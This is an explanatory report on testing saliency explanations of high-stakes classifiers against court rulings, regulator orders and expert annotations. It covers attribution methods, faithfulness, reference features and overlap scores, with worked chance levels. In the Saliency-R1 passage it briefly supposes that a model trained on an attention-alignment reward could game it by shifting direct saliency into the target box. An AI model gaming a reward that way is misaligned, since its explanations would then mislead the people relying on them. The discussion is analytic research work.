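# Checking saliency explanations of high-stakes classifiers against rulings and expert findings

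## What the check compares and what it is meant to show

A saliency explanation, also called a feature attribution, scores each part of a model's input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by how much it contributed to the model's output. These scores are easy to compute but hard to verify. One way to test them is to take cases that a regulator, a court or an expert has examined independently and check whether the highest-scoring parts are the ones the examiner named as evidence.

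Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, built an anomaly detector that flagged 17 January 2024 in the Indian market for options on BANKNIFTY, an index of bank shares. The detector's inputs are the option's price, its implied volatility (the amount of index movement implied by the price), and the speed at which its Delta, or sensitivity to the index, changes. A saliency method called SHAP gave weight to all three. The Securities and Exchange Board of India gives its own account of the day in an interim order. The order is provisional and contested, and is reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's circular *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). In it, the Board alleges that the trading firm Jane Street spent the morning buying about 44 billion rupees'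 worth of bank shares and futures, which helped lift the index 600 points in eight minutes, while building a bearish options position 7.3 times as large. The Board alleges that the firm then sold the shares and futures and profited as the index fell.

It is unclear whether these two accounts match. The order describes distorted option prices, but much of it concerns who bought which shares, and the model's input has no column for that.

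The detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its inputs, and it flags the ones it reproduces badly. It is a classifier in the broad sense that it computes a score and compares it with a threshold. A classifier is high-stakes when people act on its output and a mistake would seriously harm someone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached that prediction. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

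### How saliency methods compute their scores

The simplest score is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score $S_c(I)$ that a network gives to class $c$ for image $I$, and define the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ as

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|.$$

A pixel scores high if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. In a colour image, a pixel's score is the largest value over its colour channels.

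Small changes can mislead, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

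$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. The baseline is also a choice.

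Grad-CAM works on a deeper layer of an image network instead of on the pixels. Such a layer consists of channels, each a small grid $A^k$ that records where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight for the channel, and then add up the weighted grids, keeping only positive values:

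$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The result is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, so software stretches it to the size of the image. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), pixel gradients are finer but noisy, while the deeper layer separates the classes better.

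SHAP, the method in the BANKNIFTY case, borrows from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the $M$ features as players who share out the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the features could become known:

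$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With three features, there are eight sets to evaluate. A feature's score is the sum of one third of what it adds on its own, one sixth of what it adds to each of the other two, and one third of what it adds to both together. For a linear model with independent features, the score simplifies to $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so most applications have to approximate the scores.

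*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. LIME randomly switches off words or patches of the input, records the original model's output each time, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original input. The coefficients are the saliency scores. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates the original model $f$ near the input $x$, the weighting $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

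Occlusion scores a region by how much the probability of a class drops when the region is covered, $f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with the region covered})$, and needs no fitted model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left its ball visible, the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball".

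In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, each layer computes attention weights, which measure how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on every other. The weights are $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$, where $Q$ and $K$ are two learned projections of the tokens and $d$ is their dimension. Researchers can read these weights directly or combine them across layers, which is called attention rollout. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists rollout among the standard methods for image transformers. Many researchers assumed that attention weights already explain the model, so that no separate explanation method is needed. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this claim needs testing like any other, and they cite work that casts doubt on it.

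These methods can disagree even when both are working correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero for both variables and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the variable that sets the minimum, while a Shapley calculation of the kind SHAP uses gives each variable half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". If a regulator's report named only $x_1$, integrated gradients would match it fully and the Shapley calculation would match it halfway, for the same model and case.

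### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement is how closely the highlighted features match the reference features, which are the parts of the input identified as evidence in the outside finding. Much of the literature calls this plausibility, but the word also has a looser sense. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful. In practice, researchers often measure plausibility by overlap with human annotations, as Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) do for hate speech and film reviews in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*.

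Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model's output depends on. It concerns only the explanation and the model, not the expert.

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how the two come apart. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed it relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Suppose a human reader says that a given post is about atheism because of its religious vocabulary. There are four possibilities:

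| | Map agrees with the reader | Map does not agree with the reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful map** | Classifier uses the religious words; map marks them | Classifier uses the header words; map marks them |
| **Unfaithful map** | Classifier uses the header words; map marks the religious words | Classifier uses the religious words; map marks the header words |

Ribeiro and colleagues' finding belongs in the top right cell. The bottom left cell is the dangerous one, because everything looks fine. Comparing the map with the reader's reasons shows which column a case belongs in, but not which row. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 sources on how to evaluate explanations, likewise notes that someone looking at a strange heatmap cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

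Agreement can also be low when the saliency map is right. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a butterfly on a leaf in which some of the credit goes to the leaf. Checked against an annotator's box around the butterfly, that credit would count as an error, yet the leaf may well be evidence. The map and the finding may also address different questions. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and the right map for one can be wrong for the other. Most saliency methods address the first sort of question, while a regulator usually has to answer the second, such as why a case is manipulation and not an ordinary volatile day.

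### Three claims that a match is used to support

Researchers use matches between explanations and rulings or expert findings as evidence for a further claim. The claim closest to the data is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used.

People also use a match to argue that the model relies on relevant evidence. Buyers and supervisors mostly want to know this about the model, because it bears on cases nobody has examined yet. A faithful map isn't enough to establish it, since the map may show that the model relies on irrelevant evidence. The map of the newsgroup classifier, for example, was informative because it exposed the model's reliance on the wrong words.

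Another claim is that this particular decision is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting a model from trusting a prediction, and each can fail without the other. The newsgroup classifier reached many correct answers by using message headers. Conversely, two of the BANKNIFTY detector's highest-scoring alerts fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's general election results came in, and the order does not list those days. Sharp moves in option prices are relevant evidence of manipulation, but the alerts may still be false, as Chen and Hybinette acknowledge.

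When a case already has a finding, the saliency map adds almost nothing to the claim that the classifier's decision was right. For example, if the Indian regulator is right about 17 January, the alert was right, whichever inputs SHAP marked.

### Why people look outside the model

A person can check whether a photograph shows a husky, but there is no record of which pixels a network relied on to classify it. Dembinsky and colleagues name this missing ground truth as a central difficulty in evaluating explanations. Researchers use indirect tests instead. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. A common test removes the highlighted features and measures how much the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an image with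 pixels removed looks unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method or from an artefact of altering the data.

A ruling or expert finding seems a solid standard for checking a saliency explanation, because someone spent months on the case and wrote down reasons, ideally without having seen the model's output. Using one is better than having developers look at a few heatmaps and decide they seem sensible, which Dembinsky and colleagues criticise as open to cherry-picking and confirmation bias. Comparison with a known answer is also popular. Of the 41 groups of metrics in their review, the one that scores explanations against annotated or synthetic data has the most references, 119.

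Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human answers out of any test of faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human labels record what the model should have done, and a good explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes too. This seems right, and it limits what the check can do by itself. A regulator's order is an answer key to the question of what the evidence was. Getting from there to what the model used takes a further test, which is why the check has more steps than a comparison of two lists:

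1. Fix the model, the output that needs explaining, the saliency method and its settings (such as the baseline or the layer) before comparing anything.
2. Collect matched cases, meaning cases that have both a saliency explanation and an independent finding, whether or not the two agree. Write down how the cases came to be in the set.
3. Translate each finding into reference features among the model's actual inputs. Whoever does this should not have seen the saliency scores.
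4. Score the overlap, and compare it with the chance level, the overlap one would expect from an explanation that carries no information about the case.
5. Test faithfulness separately, for instance with a deletion test, which removes the highlighted features and measures how far the output moves.
6. Judge whether the decision was right on grounds other than the match.
7. Work out what the number of matched cases, and the way they entered the set, allow one to conclude about cases without a finding.

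## Turning a ruling or an expert's judgement into reference features

A regulator's order describes people, money and intentions, while a model's input may be a handful of numeric columns. Before comparing the order with a saliency map, someone has to decide which columns correspond to which facts in the order. This step probably leaves more room for judgement than any other, and two careful people can choose different reference features for the same case.

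### From a finding to a list of inputs

A road-building cartel case illustrates how to turn a ruling into reference features. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) trained a network to flag tenders (rounds of bidding for a contract) in which firms had colluded. Its inputs are statistics called screens, which describe how the bids in one tender are distributed, such as how much they vary relative to their average. The network also links tenders that attracted mostly the same bidders. Some of the data comes from Sweden, where courts found eight firms guilty of rigging bids. Suppose someone wants to check a saliency explanation of this network against the Swedish judgments.

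The first step would be to choose the finding and write down exactly what it decides. The Swedish courts ruled on particular firms, regions and years, but the network scores single tenders. To label single tenders, Imhof and colleagues treated all 124 of their tenders from two regions between 1995 and 2000 as collusive, although the courts had not found a systematic agreement.

The finding and the model's prediction must also concern the same question. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) needed to know which paragraphs of a case show that a state violated someone's rights. For some of their tests, they reused annotations of the paragraphs supporting the applicant's allegation of a violation, assuming that the same paragraphs serve both purposes. This is plausible, but a fact can support an allegation without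 being what persuaded the judges.

The next job is to list the facts behind the conclusion and look for a counterpart to each among the model's inputs. For the Swedish cases, the result might look like this:

| Fact in the judgments | Counterpart in the network's input |
|---|---|
| Firms coordinated their bid prices | The screens for that tender |
| Firms exchanged information | None, unless the exchange changed the bids |
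| Firms received money to stay out of a market | Indirect at best: fewer bids, and different links between tenders |
| A firm agreed not to build a mixing plant in a region | None |

Only the first row yields clear reference features, and deriving them takes some economics. A court can find that firms coordinated their bids, but someone else has to work out which statistics the coordination would change. In Switzerland, members of some cartels brought draft bids to a meeting and used the average to set the winning and losing bids, which visibly changed the distribution of bids. In a US milk cartel, collusion hardly changed the distribution. Reference features based on the screens would be wrong for that market, even if the finding of collusion was solid.

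Finally, the evaluator records next to the score which facts have no counterpart among the classifier's input features. This matters because matching the only fact that could be matched is easier than matching four out of four.

Software can do part of this work. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models detect fraud, using enforcement releases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes accounting misconduct. Liu, He and colleagues had a language model extract the company, the financial periods, the manipulation and the sum involved from the releases. They then retrieved the company's annual report for the period, along with the corrected report if there was one. Many cases drop out because the release names no traceable public company, gives no clear period or describes the manipulation too vaguely. Older cases also lack structured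 figures, since the SEC phased in machine-readable reporting only after 2009. The benchmark has 295 items for classifying the type of fraud, but only 34 for testing management's explanation of its results against the financial evidence. The remaining cases are better documented than those that dropped out and may not resemble them.

### How precisely each source locates the evidence

An enforcement release typically identifies a company's report for some period, and sometimes an item in it, such as revenue. A cartel decision identifies firms and years. A software repair is much more precise because it changes particular lines of code. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, used repairs to test explanations of vulnerability detectors, which predict whether code contains a security flaw. In the program curl, one repair changed `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. A detector had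 correctly flagged the function, but none of five explanation methods highlighted that line.

Even with a repair, the reference features could be either the lines it changes or the line where the error happens. In one of Cheng and colleagues' test programs, line 3 reserves memory for 50 characters, and line 9 tries to copy 99 characters out of it. The error happens on line 9, which they call the triggering line. The repair enlarges the reserved memory, which changes lines 3 to 5 but not line 9. An explanation that highlights only line 9 would match the triggering line exactly but include none of the repaired lines.

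Cheng and colleagues therefore scored both. For one detector and explanation method, coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for triggering lines and from 18% to 66% for fixing lines. Programmers can often fix a flaw in several ways, so the lines in the official repair aren't the only possible fixing lines. When Cheng and colleagues wrote their own repairs, the detectors still classified many of the repaired functions as vulnerable. Repairs from real projects are also noisier than those in test programs, because it is hard to tell which changes in an update relate to the flaw.

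Judges at the European Court of Human Rights number the paragraphs that set out the facts and refer back to some of them in their reasoning ("See paragraphs 2 and 4"). In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) collected these references automatically and called the cited paragraphs "silver" rationales. For 50 cases, a legal expert also marked the relevant paragraphs by hand to create "gold" rationales.

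The silver lists were usually shorter than the gold ones. They also included paragraphs that the expert had left out because the judges had cited them only for technical reasons, such as a national court's refusal to accept the applicant's allegations. Still, the tested models ranked in the same order against both lists. Citations in a judgment may therefore be good enough for comparing methods, but they are not a reliable way to decide whether an explanation is right about a particular case.

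Having an expert highlight the model's input directly avoids most of the translation, but it is expensive. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, spent thousands of euros on a study whose main part covers ten cases.

### What a finding leaves out

A finding records what the authority could prove and what the law required it to prove. The Swedish courts could not connect the agreements in one region or year with those in others, so their judgments describe separate incidents. The incidents may have been separate, or there may not have been enough evidence to connect them. An authority that can win its case with three facts also has little reason to record a fourth. If the model relied on the fourth fact, a saliency map that correctly shows this will get a lower score. Simplified labels omit more detail. When a company had committed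 several kinds of misconduct, Liu and colleagues' annotators recorded only the dominant one.

Authorities also choose which cases to pursue, as the Indian regulator did with the trading days in its order. The Japanese region of Okinawa divides its public contracts into four markets by value, and the competition authority investigated only the one with the largest contracts. Imhof and colleagues nevertheless treat 496 tenders in the other three as collusive, out of 543 collusive tenders in their Okinawan data. They do so partly because an earlier classifier had flagged 90% of the tenders there in which no sanctioned firm took part. Anyone who used these labels as independent findings would partly be checking one model against another.

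The opposite mistake is to treat a case as innocent because nobody has found wrongdoing. Swedish courts uncovered no collusion in the north of the country, so the northern tenders count as competitive in the data. Imhof and colleagues were more careful with a Californian market that had no rulings, and kept it out of the training data. Their network later classified 94% to 99% of the Californian tenders as competitive. This agrees with an earlier economic study, but there are no rulings to confirm it.

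Data of this kind has positive-only labels, meaning that some cases are confirmed and the rest are unknown. AuditFraudBench shows how misleading the resulting scores can be. In one of its tasks, models judge whether management's explanation of the company's results is correct or misleading, and five of the eight language models tested answered every item correctly. But every explanation in the task is misleading, so a program that always answered "misleading" would do just as well, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading much into the result. In another task, models judge whether a passage in a company's report is misleading. All of these passages are misleading too, and the best model recognised only 24.5% of them. With positive-only labels, a saliency check can show whether the map marks the revenue figures in fraudulent reports, but not whether it marks them just as strongly in honest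 ones.

Human rights data shows the damage that wrong negatives can do. The European Court of Human Rights rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible, without examining whether a violation occurred. Namazov and colleagues checked a 2019 dataset and found that only 1,143 of its 5,263 "non-violations" were genuine. Most of the others were inadmissible cases.

The facts in inadmissible cases nearly always open with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, while other judgments put those details in a separate section. Santosh and colleagues found that models learn this difference. Inserting the single word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation was enough to flip the models' predictions. A faithful map would highlight that word, just as LIME highlighted the message headers in the newsgroup posts.

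### The European Court of Human Rights studies

Chalkidis and colleagues worked with about 11,000 cases. Their model predicts from the facts of a case which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant accused the state of violating. It selects about 30% of the paragraphs and bases its prediction on those, so the selection is part of the model rather than a saliency map computed afterwards.

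For each of the 50 expert-annotated cases, the score was the share of the model's top n paragraphs that the expert had also marked, where n was the number of paragraphs the expert had marked in that case. The best version of the model averaged 53.6%. Random selection averaged 35.1%, which is high because the expert had marked 36% of all paragraphs. In some of the misses, the models treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as signs of torture or ill-treatment, even without concrete evidence of either.

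Santosh and colleagues used the same kind of score in 2022, but with a real saliency method, integrated gradients, applied to ordinary classifiers. They added 50 newly annotated cases. They also tried to improve the match by training a network to ignore distractions, namely the country involved, the length of the text, and predictive words that an expert on the Court had judged irrelevant. The percentages below are for the test cases:

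| What the model predicts | Random selection | Ordinary model | Model trained to ignore distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation (new annotations) | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| The same, when told which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

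The standard errors are about three points, so the ordinary model's lead over random selection could largely be noise. The extra training helped on every task, but no score reached 50%. It is hard to say how bad that is without knowing how well a second lawyer would do. Santosh and colleagues call agreement between experts a natural upper limit, but they knew of no study that had measured it.

In January 2026, Namazov and colleagues instead had a lawyer judge the extracted text. They picked ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on the right to private and family life. Expert A knew the article and outcome of each case but read only its facts, and extracted the passages that supported a violation. Two explanation methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted passages from the same cases. MaRC searches for a short part of the text that preserves the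 classifier's prediction, while ISR picks the best of several saliency methods for each case. Expert B then saw only the 30 sets of extracts and judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one.

Nine of the ten sets failed on both counts for ISR, and seven did for MaRC. Expert A's extracts were sufficient far more often, although they contained less text than MaRC's (3,959 tokens versus 5,183).

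Expert B clearly rejected the extracts, but their form may have been the reason. Many were stray dates, nouns without verbs, or sentences cut off before the important word. Such fragments would fail whatever the classifier had relied on, and whole paragraphs chosen by the same methods might have done better. However, on a measure of how much of the classifier's confidence remains when it is given only the extracts, MaRC's scored 0.61, compared with 0.25 for random ones, so the classifier can apparently reach its verdict from text in which a lawyer finds no case.

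### When experts mark different evidence

Most of these studies rely on one person's marks. Hate speech researchers more often have several people mark the same text, and the marks differ a lot. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections in which annotators highlighted the words behind their verdicts. One has about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, and the other has 7,000 Portuguese comments with two experts each. Agreement on the highlights, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese. The overlap, which is the number of words annotators shared divided by the number any of them marked, was 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese.

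One English post about immigration shows how this affects the reference features. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it offensive. All three marked the same four words. Two more words had two votes each, and another three, including "refugees" and "idiot", had one. The reference therefore has four words if the vote must be unanimous, six if a majority is enough, and nine if one vote is enough. If a saliency map marks all nine words, 44%, 67% or 100% of its marks count as correct, depending on the voting rule, which is independent of the model. A soft reference avoids the choice by weighting each word by its share of the votes, so "refugees" counts for a third.

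The rule also affects training. Muscato and colleagues trained one type of model on different versions of the highlights and measured its overlap with human marks. On the Portuguese comments, the version trained on the majority's words scored 0.716, and the one trained on every word that anyone had marked scored 0.321. On the English posts, the gap was small (0.539 against 0.484). A version trained on randomly sampled words scored slightly higher than both there, at 0.557, which suggests some caution about the overlap measure.

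Hate speech is unusually subjective, so lawyers might agree more. The little evidence available comes from the preparations for Namazov and colleagues' study, in which legal experts judged extracts one at a time. After several rounds of discussing the guidelines, their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for MaRC's extracts and 0.53 for ISR's. But they were judging passages they had been given, and independently choosing the same passages from a long judgment is presumably harder.

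### How a reference loses its independence

A match between a saliency map and a finding is informative only if neither has influenced the other. One can influence the other in several ways, some of them easy to miss.

The ruling may have supplied the training label. Imhof and colleagues trained their network on tenders they had labelled largely from rulings, which pushed it towards whatever distinguishes tenders with different labels. A label gives the verdict without the reasons, so the saliency map can still fail to match them. But a match is more likely than for a model that never learned from the authority's conclusions. Imhof and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each market with a network trained on the others, though the Okinawan markets aren't completely separate because some of the same firms bid in several of them.

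The text of the ruling may have been in the training data, a particular worry with language models because courts and regulators publish their decisions online. Namazov and colleagues tried out a language model built for legal work and noticed that it sometimes seemed to reproduce its training text in its answers. The ruling can also influence the input. Staff at the European Court of Human Rights draft the facts of a case during the proceedings and finalise them only after the decision. According to Santosh and colleagues, the Court may stress the national authorities' failures when it is going to find a violation, and their efforts when it is not. If a model and a lawyer both pick out the stressed paragraphs, they may agree only because both are following the drafter's emphasis.

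The person who maps the facts to features may have already seen the model's explanation, which can bias the mapping. In the Swedish table, payment for staying out of a market has at best an indirect counterpart among the features. Someone who knows that the saliency map highlights the links between tenders will be tempted to count that counterpart. Muscato and colleagues also ran a small study in which five people looked at a model's highlights and rated, among other things, whether they would have chosen similar words. Such ratings measure whether people accept the model's choice, which is a weaker test than whether they would make the same choice unprompted.

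Finally, the developers may have trained the model to agree. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, did this openly, with the aim of making models that answer questions about images look at the right part of the picture. They used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the relevant region. For every answer that the model generates, they compute a saliency score $s_i$ for each point of the image and then the share of the total that lies inside the box:

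$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} s_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} s_i}.$$

The reward adds this share to 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the required format, so a correct, well-formatted answer with 60% of its saliency inside the box earns 2.6 points. The model generates eight answers to each question, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

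Gong and colleagues report better answers as well as better alignment, so the method may well be useful. But after such training, a high overlap with human boxes mainly shows that the training worked. They describe alignment as a measure of faithful reasoning, but this report calls it agreement. Their saliency score counts only the direct contribution of each part of the image, so the model could in principle earn the reward by shifting that contribution into the box while other regions kept their indirect influence. However, they cite earlier work that found this indirect influence to be small.

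Testing a model against a different set of human marks from the one used in training doesn't make the test fully independent, because the two sets usually overlap. Chalkidis and colleagues trained one version of their model to select the paragraphs that the judges had cited, then scored it against an expert's marks. It reached 51.4%, slightly less than the best version trained without the judges' citations. A higher score would have been hard to interpret, since the judges and the expert often point to the same paragraphs.

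## Scoring the overlap and finding the chance level

Once the reference features are fixed, there are many ways to score a saliency map against them. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on which measures to use for evaluating explanations. The choice matters because the same map can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A score also means little unless we know what an uninformative map would get.

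### Seven ways to score one map

Suppose a classifier has 20 input columns and a ruling names 5 of them. A saliency map gives each column a score. The scores sum to 1, and their squares sum to 0.107. The five named columns rank first, third, fourth, ninth and fourteenth, with scores of 0.20, 0.12, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, so three of the map's top five columns are in the ruling.

In the table below, $N$ is the number of features and $R$ is the set of $m$ reference features. The score of feature $i$ is $a_i$, with negative scores set to zero, and $h_k$ is the number of reference features among the map's top $k$. The last column shows the average result of randomly shuffling the map's scores among the 20 features.

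| Score | Formula | This map | Shuffled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 if the top feature is in $R$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Precision at $k$ (here 5) | $h_k / k$ | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Intersection over union | $h_k / (k + m - h_k)$ | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Average precision | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_r h_r / r$, over the ranks $r$ of the reference features | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Relevance mass | $\sum_{i \in R} a_i \,/\, \sum_i a_i$ | 0.47 | 0.25 |
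| Enrichment | relevance mass divided by $m/N$ | 1.88 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | $\sum_{i \in R} a_i \,/\, \sqrt{m \sum_i a_i^2}$ | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The pointing game scores each map only by its highest-scoring feature, which gives a hit rate over many cases. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, argues for a hit rate rather than intersection over union, because a model can attend to the right part of the body without its map tracing the exact outline of the lesion. That is a fair point about images, but a map can count as a hit even when most of its weight is on irrelevant features.

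The human rights studies use precision at $k$, the share of the top $k$ features that the finding names. The order of features within the top $k$ does not affect the score. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) applies the same measure to the most salient pixels of medical images.

Intersection over union penalises a map both for highlighting features outside the reference and for missing features inside it. It needs a cut-off for what counts as highlighted, and that cut-off can limit the score. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, counts the top 20% of each map as highlighted. If a tumour fills 2% of the scan, even a map that ranks every tumour pixel first scores only 2/20, or 0.1. For text, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale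 Regularization* (2026) puts the cut-off at the median, so at least half the words count as highlighted. If the annotators marked a tenth of the words, the best possible score is 0.2.

Average precision avoids the cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at each rank in the map where a reference feature appears. In the example, that is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/9 + 5/14)/5. It depends only on the order of the features, not on the gaps between their scores. With few features, its chance level is noticeably higher than the share of features in the reference. In the example, the chance level is 0.35, although the ruling names only a quarter of the columns.

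Relevance mass is the share of the map's weight that falls inside the reference region, and Gong and colleagues built it into their training reward. *SAIL* (2026), a study of eye scans, calculates it for each layer of the retina, which is useful when a finding concerns one region out of several. Asare calls the same quantity "energy in mask" and points out that its chance level equals the share of the image that the tumour covers, so a high score is easy to get when the reference region is large.

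Enrichment corrects for this by dividing by the region's share of the area, so a map that spreads its weight evenly scores 1. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, use it to measure how strongly maps of chest X-rays concentrate on the chest. For one of their two networks, the medians at three sites were between 1.55 and 1.67. The highest possible score depends on the region's size. It is 2 for a region that fills half the image and 20 for one that fills a twentieth.

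Cosine similarity treats the map and the reference as two lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. It can also compare two saliency methods, as in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). When the reference consists of ones and zeros, a vague map can score higher than a specific but wrong one. For example, a flat map that gives each of the 20 columns 0.05 carries no information, but it scores $\sqrt{5/20} = 0.5$, compared with 0.34 for the shuffled map.

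The choice of score can determine which method ranks higher. *READ* (2026) introduces a saliency method for video classifiers and compares it with an older one, MambaLRP, on 300 clips in which annotators had boxed the relevant objects. MambaLRP's peak fell inside the boxes more often, but the new method had a larger share of its weight there. This held for all three sizes of the classifier. It seems best to choose the score before looking at any maps, based on what the finding specifies. If a ruling names a handful of columns without ranking them, precision at $k$ is a natural choice, with $k$ equal to the number of columns named.

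### The chance level for one case

How impressive is it that three of the map's top five columns are in the ruling? If a map carried no information, its top five would be a random draw from the 20 columns. The hypergeometric formula gives the probability that such a draw contains exactly $h$ of the named columns:

$$P(h) = \frac{\binom{m}{h}\binom{N-m}{k-h}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

With $N = 20$ and $m = k = 5$, there are 15,504 possible draws. For $h = 3$, there are 10 ways to choose three of the five named columns and 105 ways to choose two of the other fifteen, which gives 1,050 draws, or 6.8% of the total.

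| Named columns in the map's top five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for a random map | 19.4% | 44.0% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.006% |

A random map shares at least three columns with the ruling 7% of the time, so a match on three out of five is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the map is not random. The matching rule matters even more. A random map shares at least one column with the ruling 81% of the time, so an evaluator who counts any shared column as agreement will find agreement in most cases, even if the maps are random.

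In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained networks to recognise prostate cancer in small tiles of tissue images, using infrared images for some networks and ordinary stained slides for others. To check whether the networks relied on the tumour itself, the researchers took the top 1% to 10% of each saliency map and scored the tile 1 if any part of that area touched the tumour and 0 otherwise.

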